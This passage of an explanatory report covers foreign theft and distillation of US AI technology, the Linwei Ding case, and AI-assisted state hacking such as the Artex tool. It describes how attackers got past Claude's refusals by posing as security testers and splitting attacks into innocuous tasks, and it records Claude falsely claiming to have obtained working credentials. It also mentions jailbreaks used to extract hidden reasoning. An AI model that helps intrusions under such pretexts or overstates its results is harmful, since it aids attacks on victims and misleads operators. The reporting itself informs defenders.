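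They fit a simpler explanation at least as well. Alfozan may have collected the recordings to make himself more valuable in his next job, or to help a business of his own. If that job was in a Saudi AI project, the project might have gained from OpenAI's secrets without any Saudi official asking for them. Clayton would then be partly right, because the recordings could have helped another country catch up. But an ambitious employee would have acted on his own initiative, and a foreign intelligence service need not have been involved.

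The case better supports his general warning that companies should be wary. If the allegations are true, an engineer recorded dozens of OpenAI's meetings, including at least one with representatives of a foreign government, and the company found out only when somebody looked behind a television. That would be a serious insider threat regardless of who the recordings were for.

Evidence that someone abroad requested, paid for or received OpenAI's secrets would make the case for foreign espionage much stronger. Prosecutors have read some of Alfozan's WhatsApp messages with the royal, and the excerpts reported in the press are about a job. If anyone in Saudi Arabia asked him for the secrets, they may have used another channel, or prosecutors may be saving those messages for a later charge.

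## What evidence is there that foreign states steal American AI technology?

There is strong public evidence that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, but much less that foreign governments steal the technology itself. A jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit China, but the judge later threw out the espionage counts and let only the theft convictions stand. No government or leading American AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a model's weights.

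| What someone takes | What they gain | What else they need | Public evidence that a state is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of one model | Chips to run it | No confirmed case at a leading US company |
| Algorithmic secrets | Know-how they can use in every model they build | Chips for training, data, skilled staff | Proven theft by an insider, no proven state role |
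| Model outputs | Examples for teaching their own model particular skills | A fairly good model of their own, chips to train it | Strong against Chinese companies, weaker against the government |

The value of stolen weights, secrets or outputs depends on the thief. An intelligence agency that wants today's best model for its own hackers would steal the weights. A laboratory with plenty of chips would probably prefer the secrets, because weights go out of date and a good training method can last for several models. Outputs are less valuable, but anyone who can get an account can collect them, which probably helps explain why most of the public evidence concerns them.

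### Model weights

A copy of even a very large model's weights is easy to carry. The Chinese developer Z.AI designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and nearly all of them are weights. At one byte each, 3 trillion parameters take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

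Running the copy takes more hardware, because the chips have to hold all those numbers in memory at once. A single copy of a model that size would need about a dozen of Nvidia's best chips. A spy agency could get those without much trouble, but a company selling the stolen model to millions of customers would need whole data centres.

The thief could train the copy further to remove its safeguards. He could also ask it unlimited questions and train another model on the answers. But he wouldn't learn from the weights how the developer produced them, and his copy would fall behind as the developer released better models.

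The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no state has done this. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice the theft. If it does notice, it may not announce the theft.

The passages that news outlets quoted from the April White House memo on distillation describe proxy accounts and jailbreaks, neither of which requires breaking into a network. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), however, an article about the same memo, described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks to extract AI models, which gives the impression that the government has already alleged such break-ins.

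### Algorithmic secrets

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given some of the best evidence of the value of unpublished know-how. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of improvement in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and public estimates of that number had typically been too high. Outsiders had therefore credited computing power with some of what Anthropic achieved through better methods.

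"Most" allows for exceptions. One commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), an outside study, also puts many separate tests of AI models on one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that was a year behind in its methods and stole everything it was missing could reach the same result with a sixth of the computing power. That is an upper limit on what theft could save, since developers publish some of their improvements and competitors discover others themselves.

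Much of the valuable know-how concerns the later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, a summary of Kaplan's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. Kaplan used them to illustrate the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. A thief who learned only Anthropic's first-stage methods would have missed those gains.

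AI companies guard this knowledge as if it were valuable. When the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic was presumably at least as concerned about American competitors as about foreign spies.

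But stolen secrets are less useful to a laboratory with few chips. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If a stolen method makes every chip twice as productive, a laboratory with 100,000 chips gains a thousand times as much as one with 100. The thief also needs training data and engineers who can adapt the method to different hardware and software. China has large laboratories and skilled engineers, so it could make better use of such secrets than most countries.

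### The Linwei Ding case

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google cloud account, according to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The secrets concerned AI supercomputing, which links large numbers of chips to train and run big models. They did not include the weights of a Google model.

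Meanwhile he secretly negotiated to become chief technology officer of a startup in China, then founded his own there and became its chief executive. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer on all 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The U.S. Department of Justice said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

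That press release is now out of date because the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out part of the verdict on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He acquitted Ding of the espionage counts and upheld the theft counts, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and ruled that the evidence did not prove Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

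On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, far below the maximum, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that he is appealing against his conviction.

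The best evidence linking Ding's theft to the Chinese state comes from what he wrote when seeking money. His presentations to investors stressed that national policy prioritised AI. In late 2023 he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, saying he planned to help China reach an internationally competitive level of computing power. An entrepreneur in Shanghai would probably write such things whether or not any official knew about the stolen files. But the programme does suggest how a government could profit from theft without ordering it, by paying people who return with foreign expertise without checking closely where they got it.

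On 19 October, three days after Clayton's interview, the State Department announced sanctions against Ding's company, along with the Chinese startup investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected to MiraclePlus. The sanctions law covers significant theft of American trade secrets and the people who profit from it, so the department did not need to show that Beijing was involved. The case is good evidence that one employee can take a great deal from a leading AI company, but it does little to show that a state sent Ding to do it.

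### How distillation works

Suppose a Chinese company wants its model to be better at fixing faulty software. It could distil that skill from an American model roughly as follows.

1. The company gets access. American developers restrict use from China, so it may buy access through a reseller that hides where the requests come from.
2. Its engineers prepare thousands of pieces of faulty code, and a program sends them to the American model automatically.
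3. Other software tests each answer. It keeps the repairs that work and throws away the rest.
4. The company trains its own model, the "student", on the surviving pairs of problem and answer. Each pair changes the student's weights slightly, so that it becomes more likely to give that kind of answer. With enough examples it also improves on faults it has never seen.
5. The engineers test the student, find the kinds of faults it still misses, and go back to the American model with more questions about those.

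Companies especially want the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A student model trained on this reasoning can imitate the steps instead of having to work out the method from finished answers. Some developers hide the full reasoning from customers, partly to prevent this.

The amounts of data can be small. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

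Alibaba's model was already capable before the Shanghai researchers started. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and training the student model still takes computing power. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

### What the companies and the US government have alleged

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said that others had distilled their models without permission. According to the legal and national security publication Lawfare, Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic named Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

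Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might easily send that many, so the company could not have caught most of these accounts by checking each one for heavy use. The companies have a commercial reason to accuse their rivals of copying, but they also hold the account records, so they are in the best position to know what happened.

The science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in the White House memo of 23 April that the proxy accounts numbered in the tens of thousands, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He also wrote that distillation lets foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and lets them remove safeguards in the process.

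On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six companies reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

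Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. MiniMax allegedly used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software work and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure left out the true cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained by distillation.

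The advisory contains some careless errors, though. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on for free. These errors don't disprove the main accusation, which fits what the American companies had already reported, but they are a reason to be wary of the details.

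The agencies said only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government had ordered or paid for their actions. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, to make AI cheaper and easier for manufacturers to use, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

The link to the state is closer in military research. An earlier Reuters review, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that researchers connected to the People's Liberation Army and other military institutions widely used distillation, including from leading American models, to build specialised systems. The researchers described this work in papers, which is unusual for espionage.

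### China's reply

Chinese officials said privately in July, at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu, that distillation is a standard technique. The Americans warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and accused Washington of trying to suppress competition. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that developers around the world use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The state newspaper Global Times published the reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In July the ministry had said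 that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

Beijing is right about distillation, which the American advisory itself calls legitimate and useful. The agencies object to how the Chinese companies got access. The ministry's reported reply does not address the disguised accounts, the most damaging part of the accusation. When American firms use Chinese models, it matters whether the owners allow it. Several Chinese developers publish their weights for download, and a company that distils such a model within the licence terms has no reason to conceal it.

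### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The September advisory calls it the "core" of the six companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

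By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. Z.AI had planned to release its flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date, and an unnamed person cited by The Business Times said the new safeguards were part of the reason. Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The delay and the switch suggest that distillation is more than a minor convenience for these companies.

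Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company said a new design let it match models three or four times its size. If that claim is even roughly true, Z.AI's engineers are contributing a lot themselves. Chips also seem to matter at least as much as answers from American models. People familiar with the matter said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power.

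The official's "main reason" claim looks too strong, or at least unproven. Nobody outside the Chinese companies can say how good their models would have been without American data. The companies have an interest in playing down that data's role, and American officials who want tighter restrictions have an interest in playing it up. It is safer to say that distillation saves Chinese developers time and money, and that they would still be serious competitors without it.

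### Is distillation espionage?

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, mostly isn't theft in the ordinary sense of secretly taking confidential information, because AI companies sell those outputs to customers. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using their outputs to build competing models, but breaking those terms normally leads to a contract dispute or a closed account.

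A carmaker does something similar when it buys a rival's car and takes it apart to learn from it, and few people would call its engineers spies. People would think differently if the carmaker had bought a thousand cars under false names after the rival refused to sell to it.

The alleged campaigns have that second element. The companies used disguised accounts because American developers would have refused to serve them openly. Some allegedly tried to extract reasoning that developers hide from customers, or used jailbreaks to expose what Kratsios called "proprietary information". A model's hidden reasoning is much closer to a trade secret than an ordinary answer is, and extracting it through deceptive prompts is closer to spying. A court might also treat the false accounts as fraud, however it ruled on the copying.

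If a company distils a rival's model to improve its own product, it could be accused of commercial espionage at most. Calling that state-sponsored would require evidence that the government directed the work or that the company did it on the government's behalf. The public allegation of "awareness" falls short of that. Clayton's phrase on CNBC, "commercial and state-sponsored espionage", could cover distillation only if commercial espionage is defined loosely.

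### What the public record leaves out

Much of the best evidence, if it exists, would be secret. An intelligence agency that learned of a theft by reading a foreign government's messages could not publish the proof without revealing that it was reading them. A company whose model weights were stolen might tell the FBI but say as little as possible to customers and investors.

Criminal cases are a skewed sample as well. Prosecutors can bring an engineer in California to trial, but they can rarely do the same to a hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service and stays in his own country. Careless thieves are also easier to catch. Ding stored Google's secrets in a Google Cloud account, and a trained agent would probably have been more careful. The low number of proven cases is therefore a poor guide to the total number of thefts.

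The gap in the evidence is not a reason to assume the worst. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that foreign spies were targeting American AI laboratories. That is likely true, but targeting a company is easier than getting its model weights. An indictment of foreign intelligence officers for copying a model, or a company's announcement that a state had taken its weights, would be much stronger evidence of theft. Clayton may have seen classified evidence of such a theft, but his reported remarks on CNBC did not confirm one.

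## How do foreign states use AI to spy, and how does AI help defenders?

Foreign states mostly use AI to do familiar kinds of spying faster, with fewer people and against more targets. The public evidence is strongest for China and North Korea and thin for Russia and Iran. Defenders use the same kinds of models to find software flaws before attackers do, but repairing the flaws takes longer than finding them and can cause outages. Most of this fits Clayton's remark on CNBC that AI "amplifies" risks the country already faced.

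### What AI changes for a spy service

Much of the recent evidence concerns Artex, a hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in July 2026. The engineer said it was for authorised penetration testing, in which an organisation lets someone attack its systems to find weak points. Others soon used it without permission. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), Artex has no AI model of its own, so it connects to outside models and uses them as "agents", which choose a step towards a goal, carry it out and react to the result.

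Agents let a small team attack many more targets, because people no longer have to study each network themselves. This probably matters most for organisations that a spy service would once have ignored as too minor, such as a defence company's small suppliers. The FBI warned that Artex is good at finding weak points in neglected systems, including supplier portals, and that hackers can move from there into larger organisations.

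Attacks are also faster. The FBI said some Artex intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access, the kind of control an administrator has, in under three hours. SecurityBrief Asia reported that in a case Google observed in the second quarter of 2026, attackers planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. An organisation whose staff check security alerts only in the morning could lose its data overnight.

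AI also reduces the skill hackers need. This helps a country with few trained hackers more than it helps China, which has many. It also helps criminals and amateurs, so a sophisticated intrusion is weaker evidence than it was that a government is responsible. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covered a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*).

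Language is less of a barrier too. Clumsy English used to give away many fraudulent emails, but a chatbot can write a fluent one that mentions the recipient's job.

Spies can also use AI after a theft. A spy service may steal millions of documents and have only a few analysts who can read the language. A model can translate and summarise the documents, then pick out the few dozen worth an analyst's time. Chinese and North Korean hackers already use AI to analyse stolen information, according to *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This may be more common than public reports suggest, because victims cannot see what happens on the spies' own computers.

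The current tools' main drawback for spies is that they attract attention. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive cyber firm Twenty, said their users give up stealth and depth for speed (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). That may not matter to a criminal who wants to grab data and demand a ransom, but an intelligence service often wants to stay in a network for years without anyone noticing.

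Microsoft's findings on Artex support Clayton's word "amplifies". The company said the tool "does not introduce new attack techniques" and relies on common ones (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*). China's best-known recent spying operation also came two years before Artex. In 2024 the hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine telecommunications companies and allegedly accessed communications from Donald Trump's phone.

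Some malicious software comes closer to being new. Google described a program called PROMPTSPY that has an AI model examine the infected computer and write commands to suit it. A human hacker can do much the same, but not on thousands of computers at once.

### A campaign run largely by Claude

The most detailed public account of a state using AI to spy is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the report, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

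Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The attackers got around this by pretending to work for cybersecurity firms testing defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
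|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Scouting | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested an attack (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the plan and approved it (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Tried stolen login details on other systems | Approved access to the most sensitive systems |
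| Taking data | Copied it and sorted it by intelligence value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |

The times, which come from two examples in Anthropic's account, are more informative than the overall percentage, which covers only tactical work. Counting the work of building the system that gave Claude its tasks would raise the human share. But a person who needs ten minutes to approve four hours of work could, in principle, supervise two dozen attacks in those four hours.

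Claude's mistakes slowed the operators down because people had to check its results. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but that was a 2025 model, and newer ones are much more capable, so defenders shouldn't count on attackers' models continuing to make so many errors.

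Security researchers criticised Anthropic at the time for publishing so little evidence. The company did not name any victims or explain how it had traced the group to the Chinese state. It also left out technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other organisations could have looked for in their own records. The FBI did include such addresses in a December 2026 notice about AI-enabled attacks. Anthropic said it had privately informed the authorities and, where appropriate, the organisations affected.

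Anthropic had mixed incentives in telling this story. The company used it to advertise Claude's abilities and recommend AI for cyber defence, but it was also embarrassing, because Claude had helped hackers get into government agencies. Anthropic holds the account records, so its description of what the hackers asked Claude to do is probably reliable. Its attribution of the hacking to the Chinese state is harder to assess, because outsiders have almost nothing to check it against.

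### What each country does with AI

Six hacking groups have used Artex to speed up work they already did, such as scouting networks and attacking passwords, according to Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026). They include Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, which are both backed by the Chinese state.

US officials also suspect China of using Artex against American agencies. In November, the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Clayton's office discovered a breach of a system that analyses public information. The hackers exposed some unclassified material but nothing classified, people familiar with the matter told The New York Times (republished in The Straits Times as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, 2026). Investigators did not yet know who was responsible, but two of the people said early signs, including the use of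 Artex, pointed to China.

The choice of Artex was weak evidence because anyone could download it until its developer withdrew the code on 8 October. Copies still circulate, and criminals have used the tool to steal personal information from South Korean financial institutions.

By 4 December officials were more confident, and told The New York Times that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent breaches. Some officials and experts thought these included breaches of the FBI's national crime database and the Agriculture Department. Constantin reported that SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, also gave the newspaper research from a server the hackers appeared to have rented, so investigators seem to have more evidence than the choice of tool. "Tied to China" is still a loose description, because Chinese intelligence relies on many private contractors as well as its own staff.

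Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and China has historically denied cyberespionage, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. The Jerusalem Post's headline called the breached systems "classified", which conflicts with the earlier account of the spy agencies' system. It was unclear how much damage any of the breaches had done.

Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, reported that another suspected Chinese group ran AI models inside cloud systems it had already breached, using its victims' computing power. This allowed the group to use AI with less outside monitoring. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America.

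North Korean hackers use AI heavily to deceive people. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), a summary of Microsoft research, reports that one group posed as recruiters for three fake companies in a single week in June 2026, each with its own web addresses and social media profiles. Another group produced more than 100 files to lure particular targets. It created dozens of them within minutes, according to data in the files, and Microsoft considered it very likely that an AI platform had generated them.

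Microsoft judged that three North Korean groups now use AI throughout their work, but that people still direct the operations. The groups' goals are mostly unchanged. North Korea specialised in fake job offers well before chatbots could write them, so this is probably the clearest example of AI amplifying an existing threat.

**Russia.** The best recent lead on Russia is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which, according to Otto, described a "Russian-aligned" espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. That term can cover hackers who support the Russian government without taking orders from it. Google has also linked some AI-related hacking to suspected Russian groups. Neither finding shows how much Russia's intelligence services rely on AI.

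**Iran.** Cyberwarzone's *AI Weaponization* reports that the Iranian group APT42 has used AI to write more convincing messages to its targets and to build its own software tools faster. These improvements are useful but much more modest than having an agent carry out most of an attack.

These differences between countries partly reflect what AI companies can observe. Anthropic and Google can see what people ask their own models, but not what an Iranian or Russian hacker does with a model on a private computer. The FBI found that Chinese models, particularly cheap ones from DeepSeek, were the most common on the attackers' Artex systems it described. It attributed this partly to the models' lack of visible safeguards when users presented their requests as penetration testing. The limited record on Russia and Iran is therefore weak evidence that they use AI less.

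### How the same models help defenders

Spies and defenders need the same skills to find a flaw in software. Suppose an AI model reads the code for a hospital's appointment system and finds that anyone can open a patient's file by changing a number in a web address. The hospital could use this to fix the system, but a spy could use it to collect medical records.

This makes it difficult to allow one use and block the other. Penetration testers also ask models to break into systems, and a model often can't tell whether the owner has agreed. The operators who used Claude exploited this by posing as testers, and Artex began as a testing tool. A developer that blocked all such requests would stop some attackers from using its model, but also people trying to protect their own networks.

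Defenders have some advantages. They can usually give a model their full source code, while an outsider may have to guess how the system works. They can also run the model for weeks without worrying about being noticed. A software company that finds a flaw before releasing a product can fix it before it affects any customers.

AI can also help catch intruders. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign. Microsoft says the most reliable sign of Artex is that it sends a wide variety of requests in a short time and quickly retries the ones that fail. Software can watch for this pattern and cut off the connection within seconds. The FBI also said such attacks are noisy, but warned that they can finish before people have time to organise a response.

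Anthropic has argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. The company sells Claude, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still sound, because attackers would have other models if Anthropic withdrew its own, but it only shows that defenders are better off with AI than without it. They could still be worse off than before either side had it.

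### The patching problem

Finding a flaw does not make anyone safer until somebody repairs it. The software's maker has to write and test a patch, a small change to the code that fixes the flaw. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the patch, often after testing it with its own systems. Attackers can study the patch as soon as it appears and work out which flaw it repairs, so organisations that have not installed it are then in more danger than before.

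Artex takes advantage of this delay. Constantin reported that it typically exploits known flaws that its victims have not patched. For many victims, then, the problem was slow patching, and a model that found more flaws would only have given them more to fix. A model can also help write and test patches, but it can't replace an old machine that the manufacturer no longer supports, or get a hospital to shut down its records system for an afternoon.

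Patching quickly is also risky. A patch changes working software, and if an organisation skips some of the testing, the change may break something else. A spy agency might have to choose between leaving a known security hole open for two weeks and risking a failure tomorrow.

This dilemma became prominent in November 2026, when Microsoft 365, several large banks and the NSA all had outages within a week, and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by cyberattacks. But organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and patching in a hurry can itself cause failures. Clayton attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching.

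His explanation is plausible, but the public cannot check it. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the NSA said some of its internal systems had failed during scheduled routine maintenance. Routine maintenance often includes patching, so his account is compatible with the agency's. But "routine" does not suggest an urgent response to AI's discoveries, and the reports do not identify the flaws the agency was repairing. Officials attributed the grounded flights to a router maintenance problem, which need not have involved AI.

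In a real attack that week, hackers exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a service that companies use to improve their websites, and put malicious code on sites belonging to at least 178 organisations. They needed only one flaw because the organisations shared a supplier. Sharing a supplier can also help defenders, because a supplier that runs its software centrally can fix it for all its customers at once.

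Clayton played down the danger when asked about the breach of the FBI's crime database. On 22 November he told ABC that cyber incidents had "been part of the American economy" for a long time and that the FBI was dealing with this one in the ordinary course. Such breaches are common, but if AI amplifies the risk, as he said in October, that approach may be too slow. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), published two weeks later, described a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, with government and law enforcement among the targets. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reported that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had already responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools.

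### The December 2026 cryptographic findings

Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, passwords and payments secret, may be the hardest to fix. Most encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely difficult to reverse without a key. If someone finds a shortcut for reversing one of these calculations, every system that relies on it becomes weaker, however carefully its owners have patched it.

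In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their models found the weaknesses during pre-release testing. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

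They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, but said in a joint statement with other US officials that the risk was not immediate and widespread.

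Telling the government first gave defenders a head start. The NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to move to the newer standards faster, and both companies brought their switch forward to the first half of 2027. If the companies had published the method immediately, spies could have used it while most organisations were still working out which of their systems were affected.

But the NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American networks, so it could use the same weaknesses to spy. No public evidence shows that it has done so. Clayton's division between good and "nefarious" uses is less clear here, because Americans would probably call such spying legitimate and the targeted governments would not.

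Secrecy probably won't last forever either. Two companies separately found weaknesses of this kind, which suggests that others could too, including a foreign government that would have no reason to announce it. Replacing the encryption also protects only future messages. A spy service that has stored intercepted traffic for years could still decrypt it if it learned the method.

These findings also suggest that "amplifies" may not fully describe AI's effect on espionage. The risk is familiar, since code-breaking is one of the oldest jobs in espionage, but the models did more than speed up a hacker's usual work. They found weaknesses that human mathematicians had missed in algorithms people were relying on.

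### What decides who gains

Attackers gain most when they can exploit a flaw before defenders repair it. In some cases AI has cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from days to hours, but the speed of repairs still depends on testing, budgets and people's willingness to put up with interruptions. This probably favours attackers in the short run. That could change if models become good enough at writing and testing patches for organisations to install them automatically, and if developers use AI to remove most flaws before releasing their software.

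The balance will also differ between organisations. A large cloud company can run the best models on its own code and repair a flaw for millions of customers in a day. A county government with two technicians and a 15-year-old records system can do neither, even if someone gives it a free list of its flaws. A spy may get into a well-defended company through a weaker supplier, which the FBI warned that Artex users could do.

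## Does leading the AI race protect the United States from espionage?

Leading in AI gives the United States some protection against spies who use AI, because American defenders can find and fix weaknesses before rivals have equally strong models. In mid-2026, the lead was about four to eight months. It protects much less against theft of AI technology, since the leading country has the most worth stealing and each successful theft shortens its lead.

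### The argument in steps

Put together, Clayton's remarks on CNBC make an argument roughly like this:

1. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have significant technical capability.
2. In both attack and defence, the side with the stronger AI has the advantage.
3. So the United States must stay ahead in AI.

According to the reports, Clayton stated the first and third of these steps. The second is a reconstruction of the step he left out. Few people would dispute the first. Most of the disagreement is about the second and about an assumption behind the whole argument, that trying to get further ahead adds more security than it takes away.

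### What a lead is good for

The best recent example is Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and judged too dangerous for general release. Mythos exposed serious software flaws, and by mid-May banks and other companies were urgently fixing them, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). The US Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks and planned to work with smaller ones too.

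In September an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from China's Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone can download an open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the finding in a joint report with the House's China committee and added that users could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

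American banks therefore had roughly five months to make repairs before a model that strong was freely available. If a Chinese company had built one first, its government could have used it quietly, and the banks might have learned of the flaws only after someone had exploited them. This strongly supports Clayton's argument. The United States had a similar advantage on a smaller scale in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI could warn the government about weak cryptography because their own models had found the weaknesses.

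But a head start only helps the organisations that use it. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks without the world's best model, reportedly using a Chinese-made hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

A lead may also help in negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this case in May during a summit in Beijing, where US and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails. He told CNBC that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead, Lawder reported.

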